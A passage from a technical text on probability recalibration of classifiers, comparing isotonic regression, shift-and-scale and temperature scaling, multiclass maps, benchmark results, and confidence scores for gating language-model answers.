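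In longer runs, one merge can require another with an earlier block, which is called backward merging. With outcomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, the first four cases form two blocks, each with value 0.5. The last 0 joins the second block and lowers its value to 1/3. That is below the first block's value, so the two blocks merge and all five cases get 0.4.

When a new score falls between two scores in the fitting set, some programs use a step function. The scikit-learn library instead draws a straight line between the neighbouring values, so a new score of 0.6 in the example would become 0.75.

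### Ties and certainties

Isotonic recalibration can learn any rising curve, including the S-shaped miscalibration that the likelihood-ratio test mostly missed. When the shift-and-scale map is already right, the two methods can agree exactly. For the 300 cases with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, both return 0.182, 0.400 and 0.667.

Isotonic recalibration also improves on using the raw frequency in each bin. If each of the 87 conjectures gets the mean score of its bin, the method merges the single failure at 0.9 with the eight problems just below it, three of which GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved. All nine get a probability of 1/3, whereas the raw bin frequency would give the top problem a probability of zero.

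Isotonic recalibration can tie scores that were different. In the five-case example, 0.4 and 0.5 both become 0.5, and 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1. The original scores order five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. A tie replaces the one wrong pair, which raises the AUC on the fitting set to 0.92. On new cases, though, a score of 0.5 probably means a somewhat higher chance than 0.4, and the tie discards that information.

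The ends of the scale cause more trouble. If the highest-scoring case in the fitting set is positive, its block gets a probability of exactly 1. Suppose that cases near the top are positive 90% of the time. Counting down from the highest score, the fitting set will have nine positives on average before the first negative, and all nine will get a probability of 1. A test set of the same size will have about nine cases in that range of scores, and about one of them will be negative and have an infinite log loss. If the true rate is 99%, the run will have 99 positives on average, and the expected number of infinite losses will still be about one. More fitting cases narrow the affected range of scores but never remove it, and the same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale with probabilities of 0.

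Clipping probabilities at 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ makes the loss finite, but each such mistake still has a loss of 34.5. It is better to count one extra positive and one extra negative in each end block, as Platt did for his targets. A block with nine positives out of nine then gets a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91.

### Wrong shape against too few cases

Fitting a shift and a scale takes few cases, but if the true curve has a different shape, adding cases will not remove the resulting error. Isotonic recalibration can fit any rising curve given enough cases, but it needs more of them because it estimates each frequency from only part of the fitting set.

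Suppose the fitting set has 1,000 calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. A block of 100 cases in the middle covers scores from 0.45 to 0.55, so assigning 0.5 to the whole block is wrong by 0.05 at either end. The frequency observed in 100 cases also has a standard error of 0.05. A larger block would reduce this noise but increase the error at the ends. With n cases, the two errors balance when a block holds about n^(2/3) cases, and both are then proportional to n^(−1/3). The algorithm produces blocks of roughly this size without any tuning.

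When the shift-and-scale map has the right shape, its error is proportional to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of cases. Halving that error takes four times as many cases, while halving the error of isotonic recalibration takes eight times as many. Estimation increases the Brier score in proportion to the square of the error, so the increase shrinks like 1/n for the shift-and-scale map and like n^(−2/3) for isotonic recalibration. For evenly spread scores that are already calibrated, standard large-sample formulas put the increase at about 0.32/n for the shift-and-scale map and 0.19/n^(2/3) for isotonic recalibration. With 100 cases, the increases are 0.003 and 0.009, and with 10,000 they are 0.00003 and 0.0004.

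A wrong shape adds a constant to the first of these. The table shows roughly how many fitting cases isotonic recalibration needs to overtake the shift-and-scale map, depending on the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the true frequencies and the best shift-and-scale curve.

| Typical gap left by the best shift and scale | Fitting cases needed for isotonic to win |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80,000 |
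| 0.02 | 9,500 |
| 0.03 | 2,600 |
| 0.05 | 500 |
| none | never |

These figures are rough and assume that scores cover the whole scale evenly, but they show why no single sample size determines which method is better. A common rule of thumb reserves isotonic recalibration for fitting sets of about a thousand cases or more. That threshold is reasonable for a gap of 0.04 but far too low for a gap of 0.01.

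Isotonic recalibration needs fewer cases when the classifier uses only a handful of distinct scores, as language models often do, because it has only a handful of frequencies to estimate. It needs more when positives are rare, because every block with a value above zero must contain at least one positive. A fitting set of 10,000 cases with 20 positives can therefore give at most 21 different values.

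### Early comparisons

Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana compared isotonic recalibration with Platt scaling in 2005. Kull and colleagues cite their finding that the isotonic method needs more data, and found the same in their own experiments in 2017. They used 41 public datasets and seven kinds of classifier, and reduced every problem with more than two classes to predicting whether an example belonged to the largest class. For the original version of AdaBoost, the average ranks on log loss among four options were 1.27 for beta calibration, 2.41 for Platt's curve on raw probabilities, 3.12 for isotonic recalibration and 3.20 for no correction.

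Isotonic recalibration did poorly partly because the datasets were small. Of the 41 datasets, 23 had at most 1,000 cases, and each map was fitted to about 27% of a dataset, which left about 270 cases or fewer for each of those 23. On log loss, isotonic recalibration tended to rank better on larger datasets for all seven classifiers, with correlations between size and rank from −0.01 to −0.56. On the Brier score, it performed comparably to beta calibration. The main comparison included beta calibration, which is a three-parameter relative of the shift-and-scale map, but not the shift-and-scale map itself.

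### The January 2026 benchmark

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five recalibration methods on 21 classifiers, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to boosted trees and recent neural networks for tabular data. They used the 30 binary problems in TabArena, a curated collection of real datasets. For each problem, they trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth, and did this five times. Each time, they held out part of the training data as the fitting set.

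Two of the methods, Venn-Abers prediction and Pearsonify, are new here. Venn-Abers prediction runs isotonic recalibration twice for each new case, once with the case added to the fitting set as a negative and once as a positive. It then combines the two resulting probabilities, p₀ and p₁, into p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). In the five-case example, a new score of 0.8 gets p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 1, which combine to 0.67, while plain isotonic recalibration would give 1. The combined value can never be exactly 0 or 1. Pearsonify puts an interval around each probability and derives a single value from that interval.

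| Method | Average change in log loss | Average change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | −4.1% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | −3.9% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | smaller fall than isotonic |
| Isotonic | slight rise | −3.7% |
| Pearsonify | large rise | rise |

The averages make recalibration look more dependable than it was. Beta calibration improved log loss in 67.1% of runs and the Brier score in 57.5%. Venn-Abers improved them in 63.2% and 54.2% of runs, with fewer cases of severe damage. Isotonic recalibration improved the Brier score in 52.5% of runs, and Platt scaling improved log loss in 49.8%. Large gains on badly calibrated classifiers account for much of the difference between these shares and the averages. Three of the classifiers, including naive Bayes and nearest neighbours, tended to have a worse log loss than always predicting the base rate would give,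 so they had a lot of room to improve.

Good classifiers had little to gain from recalibration. TabICL, CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine, which were among the best on log loss, ranked ahead of their own recalibrated versions. But Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that the recalibrated versions were trained on less data, because some was set aside for recalibration, so the map may not be why they did worse. Platt's curve keeps the scores in order, and so leaves AUC unchanged, whenever its slope is positive. Yet the average AUC fell slightly with it, which suggests that the classifiers themselves had become a little worse. The benchmark is therefore more useful for deciding whether to give up training cases for recalibration than for isolating the effect of the maps.

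The benchmark is also weak evidence about the shift-and-scale map. Its formula for Platt scaling uses the classifier's score without converting it to log-odds, so it has the flaws described earlier when the classifier outputs probabilities. Beta calibration is a closer guide because it includes the shift-and-scale map as a special case. The study has no significance tests and does not compare the five methods on ECE. It does rank the uncorrected classifiers on an index related to ECE, and a forecaster that always predicts the base rate ranked first.

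### A larger benchmark with the classifiers held fixed

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, corrected stored predictions, so they didn't have to take data away from training. The classifier is the same before and after, so any change comes from the map. They included the shift-and-scale map in its proper form, under the name "Platt-logits", and scored each method by how much it reduced the loss on test cases. The table gives average reductions over 832 combinations of a classic classifier and a binary dataset. A negative number means that the method increased the loss on average.

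| Method | Brier score | Log loss | ECE, 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Shift-and-scale map | 0.0030 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Centred isotonic | 0.0030 | −0.162 | 0.011 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.0028 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Isotonic | 0.0023 | −0.162 | 0.018 |
| Platt's curve on raw probabilities | 0.0016 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Frequencies in ten equal-sized bins | −0.0044 | −0.125 | 0.024 |

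The differences at the top of the Brier column are small, and every 95% interval in that column includes zero because the datasets vary so much. On 314 combinations of newer classifiers and TabArena datasets, the shift-and-scale map and beta calibration each lowered the Brier score by 0.0025. Isotonic recalibration lowered it by 0.0015 and again raised the log loss. Only 13 combinations came from image recognition, but the uncorrected scores there were much worse. The shift-and-scale map lowered the Brier score by 0.034 on those combinations, and isotonic recalibration by 0.030.

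Centred isotonic recalibration helps to show how much the ties worsen the results. It assigns each block's frequency only to the average score in the block and joins these points with straight lines, so most scores stay distinct. It improved the Brier score more than the ordinary version did in both tabular collections, but not on the images. It still gives probabilities of 0 and 1 at the ends, and its log loss is just as bad.

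*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested a compromise between the straight line and isotonic recalibration. It added a third number that multiplies the squared log-odds, the term that appears when the two classes have unequal variances. Over 2,184 experiments, this curve lowered the average Brier score by 0.0034, compared with 0.0026 for the shift-and-scale map and 0.0025 for isotonic recalibration. It outperformed the shift-and-scale map only with larger fitting sets. The results are not independent of those from the 832 combinations above, because both studies drew on the same store of predictions. Still, they suggest that one extra number captures more of the useful curvature in these datasets than isotonic recalibration does.

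### Why the ranking depends on the measure

Isotonic recalibration ranks fifth of seven on the Brier score in the table above, joint last on log loss and second on ECE. Its log loss is poor because it can assign probabilities of 0 or 1, and a few such predictions that turn out wrong can outweigh thousands of small improvements. Venn-Abers fits nearly the same step function but avoids probabilities of 0 and 1, and it has the best log loss in the table.

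The good ECE has a less respectable cause. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts have an ECE above zero on a finite test set, because the frequency in each bin differs from the true probability by chance. With n test cases spread evenly over B bins, chance alone contributes about

0.8 · s · √(B/n)

where s is the average standard deviation of a single outcome, at most 0.5. A smooth map spreads the cases over all the bins. A staircase with five steps puts them in five bins, and each bin's frequency is then more precise. Three invented forecasters, all perfectly calibrated and tested on 1,000 cases, show the effect:

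| Forecasts | AUC | Expected Brier score | Expected ECE, 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.038 |
| The same scores rounded to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.820 | 0.170 | 0.023 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.013 |

As the forecasts become less informative, the ECE improves. The last row of the benchmark table shows the same pattern. Replacing scores with the frequencies in ten bins reduced ECE more than any other method tested, but gave the worst Brier score.

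For this reason Berta and colleagues rank methods by the change in a proper score, such as the Brier score or log loss. A map applied after training can't add information about the cases, so any improvement on a large test set must come from better calibration. If the map gives the same confidence to cases that should have different ones, the proper score gets worse.

### Choosing a method

With a few hundred fitting cases or fewer, the shift-and-scale map is the sensible default. Isotonic recalibration would beat it only if the gap were 0.05 or more, and a gap that size is hard to detect in so few cases. For rare events, a more flexible method is worth trying only when there are hundreds of positives.

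With a few thousand cases, the choice of method should depend on the expected shape of the calibration curve. A shift and a scale suit scores that are too extreme throughout, not extreme enough throughout, or simply too high. If the reliability diagram bends, or the scores are miscalibrated differently at the two ends, beta calibration or a squared term adds only one more number to fit. Isotonic recalibration is worth using when the curve has a sharp corner or a plateau that no smooth formula fits, and there are enough cases on both sides of it. If two methods seem about equally suitable, cross-validated log loss within the fitting set can be used to choose between them, provided that the end blocks have been softened first. With tens of thousands of cases, isotonic recalibration is a reasonable choice even for modest bends. None of these rising maps is right if the true frequency falls over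 part of the range.

Some uses need distinct scores whatever the sample size. If forty patients all have a corrected risk of 0.31, a hospital with ten free places cannot use that risk to choose between them. A strictly increasing map avoids this problem, as does using the original score to break ties. If cases only need sorting into a few risk groups, the ties do no harm, and Venn-Abers or a softened isotonic fit works as well as a smooth curve.

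## More than two classes

A classifier with more than two classes gives each case one score per class, and the scores add up to 1. The strictest definition of calibration applies to the whole set of scores. For example, among flowers with scores of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for three species of iris, 70%, 10% and 20% must belong to those species, respectively. *Classifier Calibration* warns that some researchers check only a much weaker property, whether the highest score in each case matches the classifier's accuracy. The ECE for more than two classes usually measures this weaker property.

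### A shift and a scale for each class

Vennos and colleagues extended the shift-and-scale map to any number of classes. The analyst picks one class as the baseline and compares every other class with it. Write p₀ for the baseline's score and pⱼ for the score of class j. Each class except the baseline has its own scale aⱼ and shift bⱼ:

log(qⱼ/q₀) = aⱼ · log(pⱼ/p₀) + bⱼ

With c classes, the analyst has to fit 2(c − 1) numbers. Two classes need two numbers and give the ordinary shift-and-scale map, while ten classes need 18. To get the corrected scores, let rⱼ = e^(bⱼ) · (pⱼ/p₀)^(aⱼ). Because the corrected scores must add up to 1,

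q₀ = 1/(1 + Σⱼ rⱼ) and qⱼ = rⱼ · q₀

Suppose an image has scores of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for truck, and truck is the baseline. Both scales are 0.5, the shift for cat is 0 and the shift for dog is log 2.

1. The odds against truck are 5 for cat and 4 for dog.
2. A scale of 0.5 takes square roots, which gives 2.24 and 2.
3. The shift doubles the figure for dog to 4 and leaves cat at 2.24.
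4. The total, including 1 for truck, is 7.24. Dividing by it gives 0.31 for cat, 0.55 for dog and 0.14 for truck.

The fit again uses maximum likelihood. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if case i belongs to class j and 0 otherwise. The likelihood is

L = Πᵢ Πⱼ qᵢⱼ^yᵢⱼ

where j now runs over all the classes, including the baseline. Only the corrected score of the true class counts, so if the animal in the example is a dog, the image contributes 0.55. Vennos and colleagues prove that the log loss is convex in the scales and shifts, as it is with two classes. At the best fit, the mean corrected score for each class equals that class's share of the fitting set.

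The likelihood-ratio test also works with c classes. Its statistic λ is still twice the drop in total log loss, but it has 2(c − 1) degrees of freedom, so the 5% limit is 9.5 for three classes and 28.9 for ten.

### The CIFAR-10 study

Vennos and colleagues tried the map on a neural network's scores for 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network was VGG Net. They fitted the 18 numbers on 8,000 images, with truck as the baseline, and tested the map on the other 2,000. They compared it with other methods, including vector scaling, which also has a scale and a shift for each class but applies them to the network's raw outputs and needs no baseline.

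| Scores | ECE | p-value of the test | Accuracy | Top labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.035 | < 0.001 | 93.0% | – |
| Multicategory map | 0.021 | 0.133 | 93.1% | 1.95% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.020 | 0.002 | 93.0% | 0% |
| Vector scaling | 0.020 | 0.142 | 93.1% | 1.8% |
| Binning | 0.025 | 0.337 | 93.2% | 0.8% |

The nine fitted scales were all between 0.62 and 0.73, so the network was overconfident throughout. For one hard-to-recognise photograph of a plane, the map lowered the score for plane from 0.94 to 0.80 and raised the score for cat from 0.04 to 0.12.

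Temperature scaling, with one parameter, does as well on ECE as the multicategory map does with 18. They differ on the test, where λ was 123 for the original scores, 24.7 after the multicategory map and, judging from the p-value, about 40 after temperature scaling. These values are directly comparable because temperature scaling is the special case of the map in which every scale is 1/T and every shift is 0, so refitting the map leads to the same best fit from any of the three sets of scores. Half the difference between two values of λ is therefore a difference in total log loss on the test images. Temperature scaling lowered the log loss by about 41 and the multicategory map by about 49, so temperature scaling achieved roughly five sixths of the map's improvement.

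Vennos and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to the cat and dog classes. The fitted shifts multiply the odds of cat relative to truck by 2.0 and the odds of dog relative to truck by 3.1. Temperature scaling cannot make these adjustments because it has no shifts.

### Is the test fair to other methods?

The test's result against temperature scaling is fair, even though the test uses the same scales and shifts as the map that Vennos and colleagues propose. The temperature was fitted without the test images, so if the temperature-scaled scores were calibrated, a p-value of 0.002 or less would occur only about once in 500 tests.

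*Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) reached the same conclusion with the resampling test described earlier, which does not depend on any method's parameters. The paper applied the test to the ECE of another network's temperature-scaled scores on CIFAR-10. The ECE of the top scores passed at the 1% level (p = 0.017), but the average of the ECEs calculated for each class failed clearly (p < 0.0001).

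A pass is much weaker evidence, as it is with two classes, especially for the multicategory map, which has already removed most of the errors the test can detect. With more classes, the test could also miss an error that affects dogs only when cat is the second most likely class. The p-values don't rank the methods either. Binning has the highest p-value in the table but a worse ECE than temperature scaling. Log loss or the Brier score on the test images would compare all the methods more fairly.

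### Predicted classes can change

Recalibration with a positive scale keeps the cases in order when there are two classes, but with more classes it can change both the order of the classes within a case and the order of the cases. In the worked example, the most likely class changed from cat to dog. On CIFAR-10, recalibration changed the top label of 39 of the 2,000 test images, but the number of correct labels rose by only about two. Most of the changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong label with another.

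Temperature scaling never changes the top label, but it can change how images rank by their score for a class. For example, if one image has scores of 0.49 for cat, 0.49 for dog and 0.02 for truck, and another has 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the second has the higher cat score. A temperature of 2 changes the cat scores to 0.45 and 0.41, so the first image then ranks higher.

Recalibration can therefore change discrimination, for better or worse. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2017) examines a model for early pregnancies that ultrasound cannot locate, which predicts whether the pregnancy has failed, is in the womb or is ectopic. In 1,422 later patients at the same hospital, recalibration slightly raised the AUC for distinguishing ectopic pregnancies from those in the womb, from 0.89 to 0.91.

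### The obesity study

Vennos and colleagues also recalibrated a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It sorted people into seven weight classes. They fitted the map's 12 numbers on 396 people and tested it on 132. The ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.073, the p-value rose from 0.014 to 0.167, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 81.1%.

These results are encouraging, but 132 people are too few to show much. The gain in accuracy amounts to three more people classified correctly. With 132 cases and 12 bins, perfectly calibrated scores could have an ECE of up to about 0.09 by chance, so an ECE of 0.073 is weak evidence of how much miscalibration remains. It is also too close to the ECEs of the two other methods, 0.078 and 0.083, to distinguish the map from them. With an average of 19 test cases per class, the p-value of 0.167 may reflect only a lack of power, and the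 chi-squared approximation is doubtful too.

The fitting set was also small, with only 396 cases. If the earlier approximation for two numbers is extended to 12, fitting them on this set adds about 0.015 to the average log loss on new cases. For CIFAR-10, with 18 numbers and 8,000 images, the increase is about 0.001. The forest's fitted scales ranged from 1.7 to 4.7, which suggests that its scores were underconfident, but the largest scale had a standard error of 0.96.

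### The choice of baseline

In ordinary multinomial logistic regression, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the predictions. In the multicategory map it does, unless all the scales are equal. For two classes j and k, neither of them the baseline, subtracting one equation from the other gives

log(qⱼ/qₖ) = bⱼ − bₖ + aⱼ · log pⱼ − aₖ · log pₖ − (aⱼ − aₖ) · log p₀

The last term makes the corrected odds between j and k depend on the baseline's score. Suppose truck is the baseline, the scale is 0.5 for cat and 1 for dog, and both shifts are 0. If an image has scores of 0.45 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.10 for truck, the corrected odds are 2.1 to 1 in favour of dog over cat. If the scores are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the corrected odds are 7 to 1, although cat and dog still have equal scores. With dog as the baseline, the corrected odds between cat and dog would be the same for both images.

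Vennos and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but report that its effects were very small in practice. That is plausible for CIFAR-10, where the scales are similar. Cutting the truck score to a hundredth of its value, with the cat and dog scores held fixed, changes the corrected odds between cat and dog by only about 13%. In the obesity study, however, halving the baseline's score changes the odds between the classes with the smallest and largest scales by a factor of about eight. Refitting with another baseline is an easy way to check for this dependence.

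Two methods remove the dependence on the choice of baseline. *Protected probabilistic classification* (2021) gives a version with one shared scale and a shift for each class, which needs c parameters and no baseline. Van Calster and colleagues keep the baseline but let the corrected log-odds of each class depend on the original log-odds of all the others. The choice of baseline then makes no difference, but the number of parameters rises to c(c − 1), or 90 for ten classes.

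### Temperature scaling does not need the logits

Vennos and colleagues argue that their map has wider uses than temperature scaling and vector scaling, which they say require access to a network's internal logits. For this reason they left both methods out of the obesity study. Here, "logits" means the raw outputs sⱼ, one per class, which the network turns into probabilities with the softmax function:

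pⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ)

Vennos and colleagues are right that nobody can recover the logits from the probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But temperature scaling doesn't need that constant. Taking logarithms gives

log pⱼ = sⱼ − C, where C = log Σₖ e^(sₖ)

and C is the same for every class in a given case. Dividing by T and applying softmax again multiplies every term by the same factor, e^(−C/T), which cancels. Temperature scaling is therefore

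qⱼ = pⱼ^(1/T) / Σₖ pₖ^(1/T)

and needs only the probabilities. Kull and colleagues pointed this out in 2019 and applied temperature scaling to random forests, among other classifiers. Berta and colleagues compared the two inputs on image classifiers and got the same Brier scores to the fifth decimal place. Vennos and colleagues could therefore have included temperature scaling in the obesity study.

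A forest can give a class a score of exactly 0 if no tree votes for it. This is at least as much of a problem for the multicategory map, which divides by the baseline class's score.

The argument is partly right about vector scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines on the logits:

qⱼ is proportional to e^(vⱼ·sⱼ + bⱼ)

Replacing sⱼ with log pⱼ subtracts vⱼ·C from the exponent, and this amount differs between classes, so it doesn't cancel. Suppose the scale vⱼ is 0.5 for cat and 1 for dog. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but it adds 5 to cat's exponent and 10 to dog's, so the corrected odds of dog against cat rise by a factor of 148.

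Vector scaling on log-probabilities is thus a different method from vector scaling on logits, but it is still usable. With two classes, the log-probability version is the same as beta calibration. On the benchmark's image collections with fewer classes, Berta and colleagues could not distinguish the two versions' results. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the version with raw logits did much worse and never improved on the uncorrected scores. They suggest that the constant, which carries no information about the probabilities, adds another possible source of error to the fit.

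### How many numbers to fit

Matrix scaling extends vector scaling by letting each class's corrected score depend on the logits of all classes. For c classes it has c(c + 1) parameters, or 110 for ten classes. The benchmark by Berta and colleagues includes 520 combinations of a classic classifier and a multiclass dataset. It omits the multicategory map but includes a simple alternative, which applies a separate shift-and-scale map to each class against all the others and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

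| Method, fitted to log-probabilities or log-odds | Numbers for ten classes | Average reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.0041 |
| Vector scaling | 20 | 0.0050 |
| Separate shift-and-scale maps | 20 | 0.0050 |
| Matrix scaling | 110 | −0.0004 |
| Matrix scaling with penalties | 110 | 0.0063 |

Without penalties, matrix scaling overfits and makes the average score slightly worse. The penalised version, which Berta and colleagues designed for small fitting sets, shrinks the parameters more strongly when there are few cases per class. It has the best result of the five, so extra parameters can help if a penalty keeps them small.

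With very many classes, even two numbers per class can be too many. The multicategory map would need 1,998 numbers for ImageNet, and fitting them on 10,000 images would add about 0.1 to the average log loss on new images. In the benchmark's ImageNet results, temperature scaling ranked above both vector scaling and the separate shift-and-scale maps.

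## When scores barely separate the outcomes

Extra parameters can remove more miscalibration, but every recalibration method only maps the scores it receives to new ones. If a classifier gives similar scores to positive and negative cases, the new scores won't separate them either. For a yes-or-no outcome, a short proof shows exactly what recalibration leaves unchanged.

### What an increasing map leaves unchanged

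A strictly increasing map g, such as the shift-and-scale map with a positive a, cannot change the AUC. If p₁ is the score of a random positive case and p₀ is the score of a random negative case, then g(p₁) > g(p₀) exactly when p₁ > p₀, and g(p₁) = g(p₀) exactly when p₁ = p₀. The AUC depends only on these two comparisons.

The same is true of the trade between coverage and error. Suppose a system acts on every answer with a score of at least t and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of answers it acts on, and the error rate is the share of those that are wrong. Shen proves that a strictly increasing map leaves every achievable pair of coverage and error as it was:

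1. Choose any threshold t for the corrected scores. The answers with g(p) ≥ t are exactly those with p at or above some threshold on the original scale. For the shift-and-scale map, that threshold has log-odds (logit(t) − b)/a.
2. The two thresholds select the same answers, so they give the same coverage and the same error rate.
3. In the other direction, any threshold u on the original scores selects the same answers as g(u) on the corrected ones.

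*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states the AUC result for every non-decreasing map, which is slightly too broad. A flat stretch in the map creates ties, which can change the AUC, as they did in the five-case isotonic example. *proxymate* (2026) requires a strictly monotone map, which rules out flat stretches.

Recalibration does change decisions at a fixed cut-off. With a positive a, a corrected score reaches 0.5 when the original log-odds reach −b/a. For the 300 cases, with a = 0.5 and b = −0.405, this happens at log-odds of 0.81, or an original score of 0.69. A cut-off of 0.5 on the original scores classifies 190 of the 300 cases correctly. After recalibration, the cases at 0.5 drop to 0.4 and count as negative, which raises the total to 210. The AUC stays at 0.72, and a cut-off of 0.69 on the original scores gives the same decisions. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*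 (2026) points out, recalibration affects where to put the threshold on a score but cannot make one score preferable to another.

### Scores with no information

If the score is unrelated to the outcome, the frequency of positives at every score is the base rate π. Log loss is strictly proper, so its expected value is lowest when every case gets a probability of π. The map does this when a = 0 and b = log(π/(1 − π)), and only then if the scores vary. As the fitting set grows, the fitted a therefore tends to 0 and every corrected score tends to the base rate, which is the perfectly calibrated but useless forecast described earlier.

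With a finite fitting set, the fitted scale a is near zero but not exactly zero. For the hockey forecaster that gave random numbers, a was 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.11.

The fitted a can also come out negative. A short calculation shows when. Start from a = 0, with b set to give every case the observed base rate π, and write x̄₁ and x̄₀ for the mean log-odds of the positive and negative cases. The derivative of the total log loss with respect to a is then

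Σᵢ xᵢ(π − yᵢ) = nπ(1 − π)(x̄₀ − x̄₁)

If the positive cases have the higher mean score, the derivative of the loss at a = 0 is negative. Because the loss is convex, the best scale a is then positive. If the positive cases have the lower mean, the best a is negative. The AUC depends on the order of the scores, not their means, so a few extreme scores can make the best a negative when the AUC is above 0.5, or positive when it is below 0.5.

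When a score is uninformative, the fitted scale a is about as likely to be negative as positive. One safeguard is to require a ≥ 0. Because the loss is convex, the restricted fit then gives exactly 0 whenever the unrestricted fit would be negative, and every case gets the base rate. Accepting a negative a, which reverses the scores, is reasonable only when the confidence interval for a lies well below zero and there is some explanation, such as swapped labels.

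### The lowest loss a score allows

Most weak scores contain some information, and the amount sets a floor under the loss. Take all the cases with a given score, and let c be the true frequency of positives among them. Any function of the score has to give these cases the same probability q. Their expected log loss is

−c log q − (1 − c) log(1 − q) = h(c) + [c log(c/q) + (1 − c) log((1 − c)/(1 − q))]

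where h(c) = −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c). The expression in square brackets, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q = c. The best possible correction replaces each score with its true frequency, and its log loss is the average of h(c) over the cases. No function of the score alone can do better, however flexible it is and whether or not it preserves the order.

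For the Brier score, *Calibeating* (2022) defines the floor as the lowest value that any relabelling of the forecasts could reach. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that every proper scoring rule has the same kind of floor. For the 300 cases, the shift-and-scale map already gives each classifier score its observed frequency, so no function of those scores can bring the total log loss below 176.7.

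Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the expected log loss of a classifier into three parts:

log loss = miscalibration + information lost between inputs and score + uncertainty left given all the inputs

Recalibration can reduce only the part of the log loss that comes from miscalibration. Suppose an input takes two equally common values, and the event happens 90% of the time with one and 10% with the other. A classifier that ignores the input and always states 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693. None of this comes from miscalibration; 0.368 comes from lost information and 0.325 from remaining uncertainty. A classifier that used the input could eliminate the 0.368, but recalibration can't, because it maps identical scores to identical scores.

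The AUC gives a rough idea of how much a calibrated score can achieve. The figures below apply when half the cases are positive and the log-odds of positive and negative cases follow normal distributions with equal variances.

| AUC | Range of the middle 90% of calibrated scores | Lowest possible Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 only | 0.250 |
| 0.55 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.248 |
| 0.60 | 0.35–0.65 | 0.242 |
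| 0.70 | 0.21–0.79 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.09–0.91 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.02–0.98 | 0.13 |

A well-calibrated classifier with an AUC of 0.6 will give hardly any case a score above 0.7, so a user who needs 90% certainty before acting will almost never get it.

### Eight confidence scores for one language model

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared eight ways to score answers from one small model, gemma-2-2b-it (about two billion parameters). They tested the scores on 10,705 validation questions, of which 98.5% came from SQuAD, where the answer is in a given passage, and the rest from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The model answered 81% of the questions correctly.

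One score came from the model's hidden state, the 2,304 numbers in its final layer after it has processed the question and its own answer. Alves and Vermeersch trained a logistic regression, which they call the confidence score head, on these numbers to predict whether the answer was correct, using about 75,000 graded answers. Three other classifiers used only the text of the passage, question and answer. The remaining scores needed no training on graded answers: the average probability of the words in the answer, the probability from a separate model for yes-or-no questions called Laya, the language model's verdict in a second call, and the confidence it output along with its answer.

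The researchers recalibrated each score with a shift and a scale on the log-odds, using ten-fold cross-fitting. They also measured the largest share of answers a system could accept without review while keeping accepted answers at least 90% or 95% accurate.

| Score | AUC | ECE before → after | Brier before → after | Accepted at 90% | Accepted at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state head | 0.88 | 0.22 → 0.006 | 0.16 → 0.09 | 85.5% | 62.1% |
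| Random forest on text | 0.80 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.19 → 0.10 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Word probabilities | 0.80 | 0.11 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.10 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Second call | 0.72 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 → 0.009 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0% | 0% |

Before recalibration, the stated confidence tied with the best scores on ECE, and the head ranked near the bottom. The head's Brier score was no better than the 0.16 from always stating the base rate, because its reliability error of 0.07 offset its resolution of 0.064. Recalibration removed nearly all of that error and left the resolution intact. The stated confidence had a reliability error of only 0.006 to remove, and its resolution was 0.012.

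A shift corrects the head's main fault well. To balance the two classes, training gave each correct answer about a third of the weight of each wrong one. This divided the learned odds by about 3, which a shift of log 3, or 1.10, reverses. Validation answers also counted as correct more often, because validation questions often had several reference answers and training questions had only one. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the validation answers against a single reference, the head's reliability error fell by about half.

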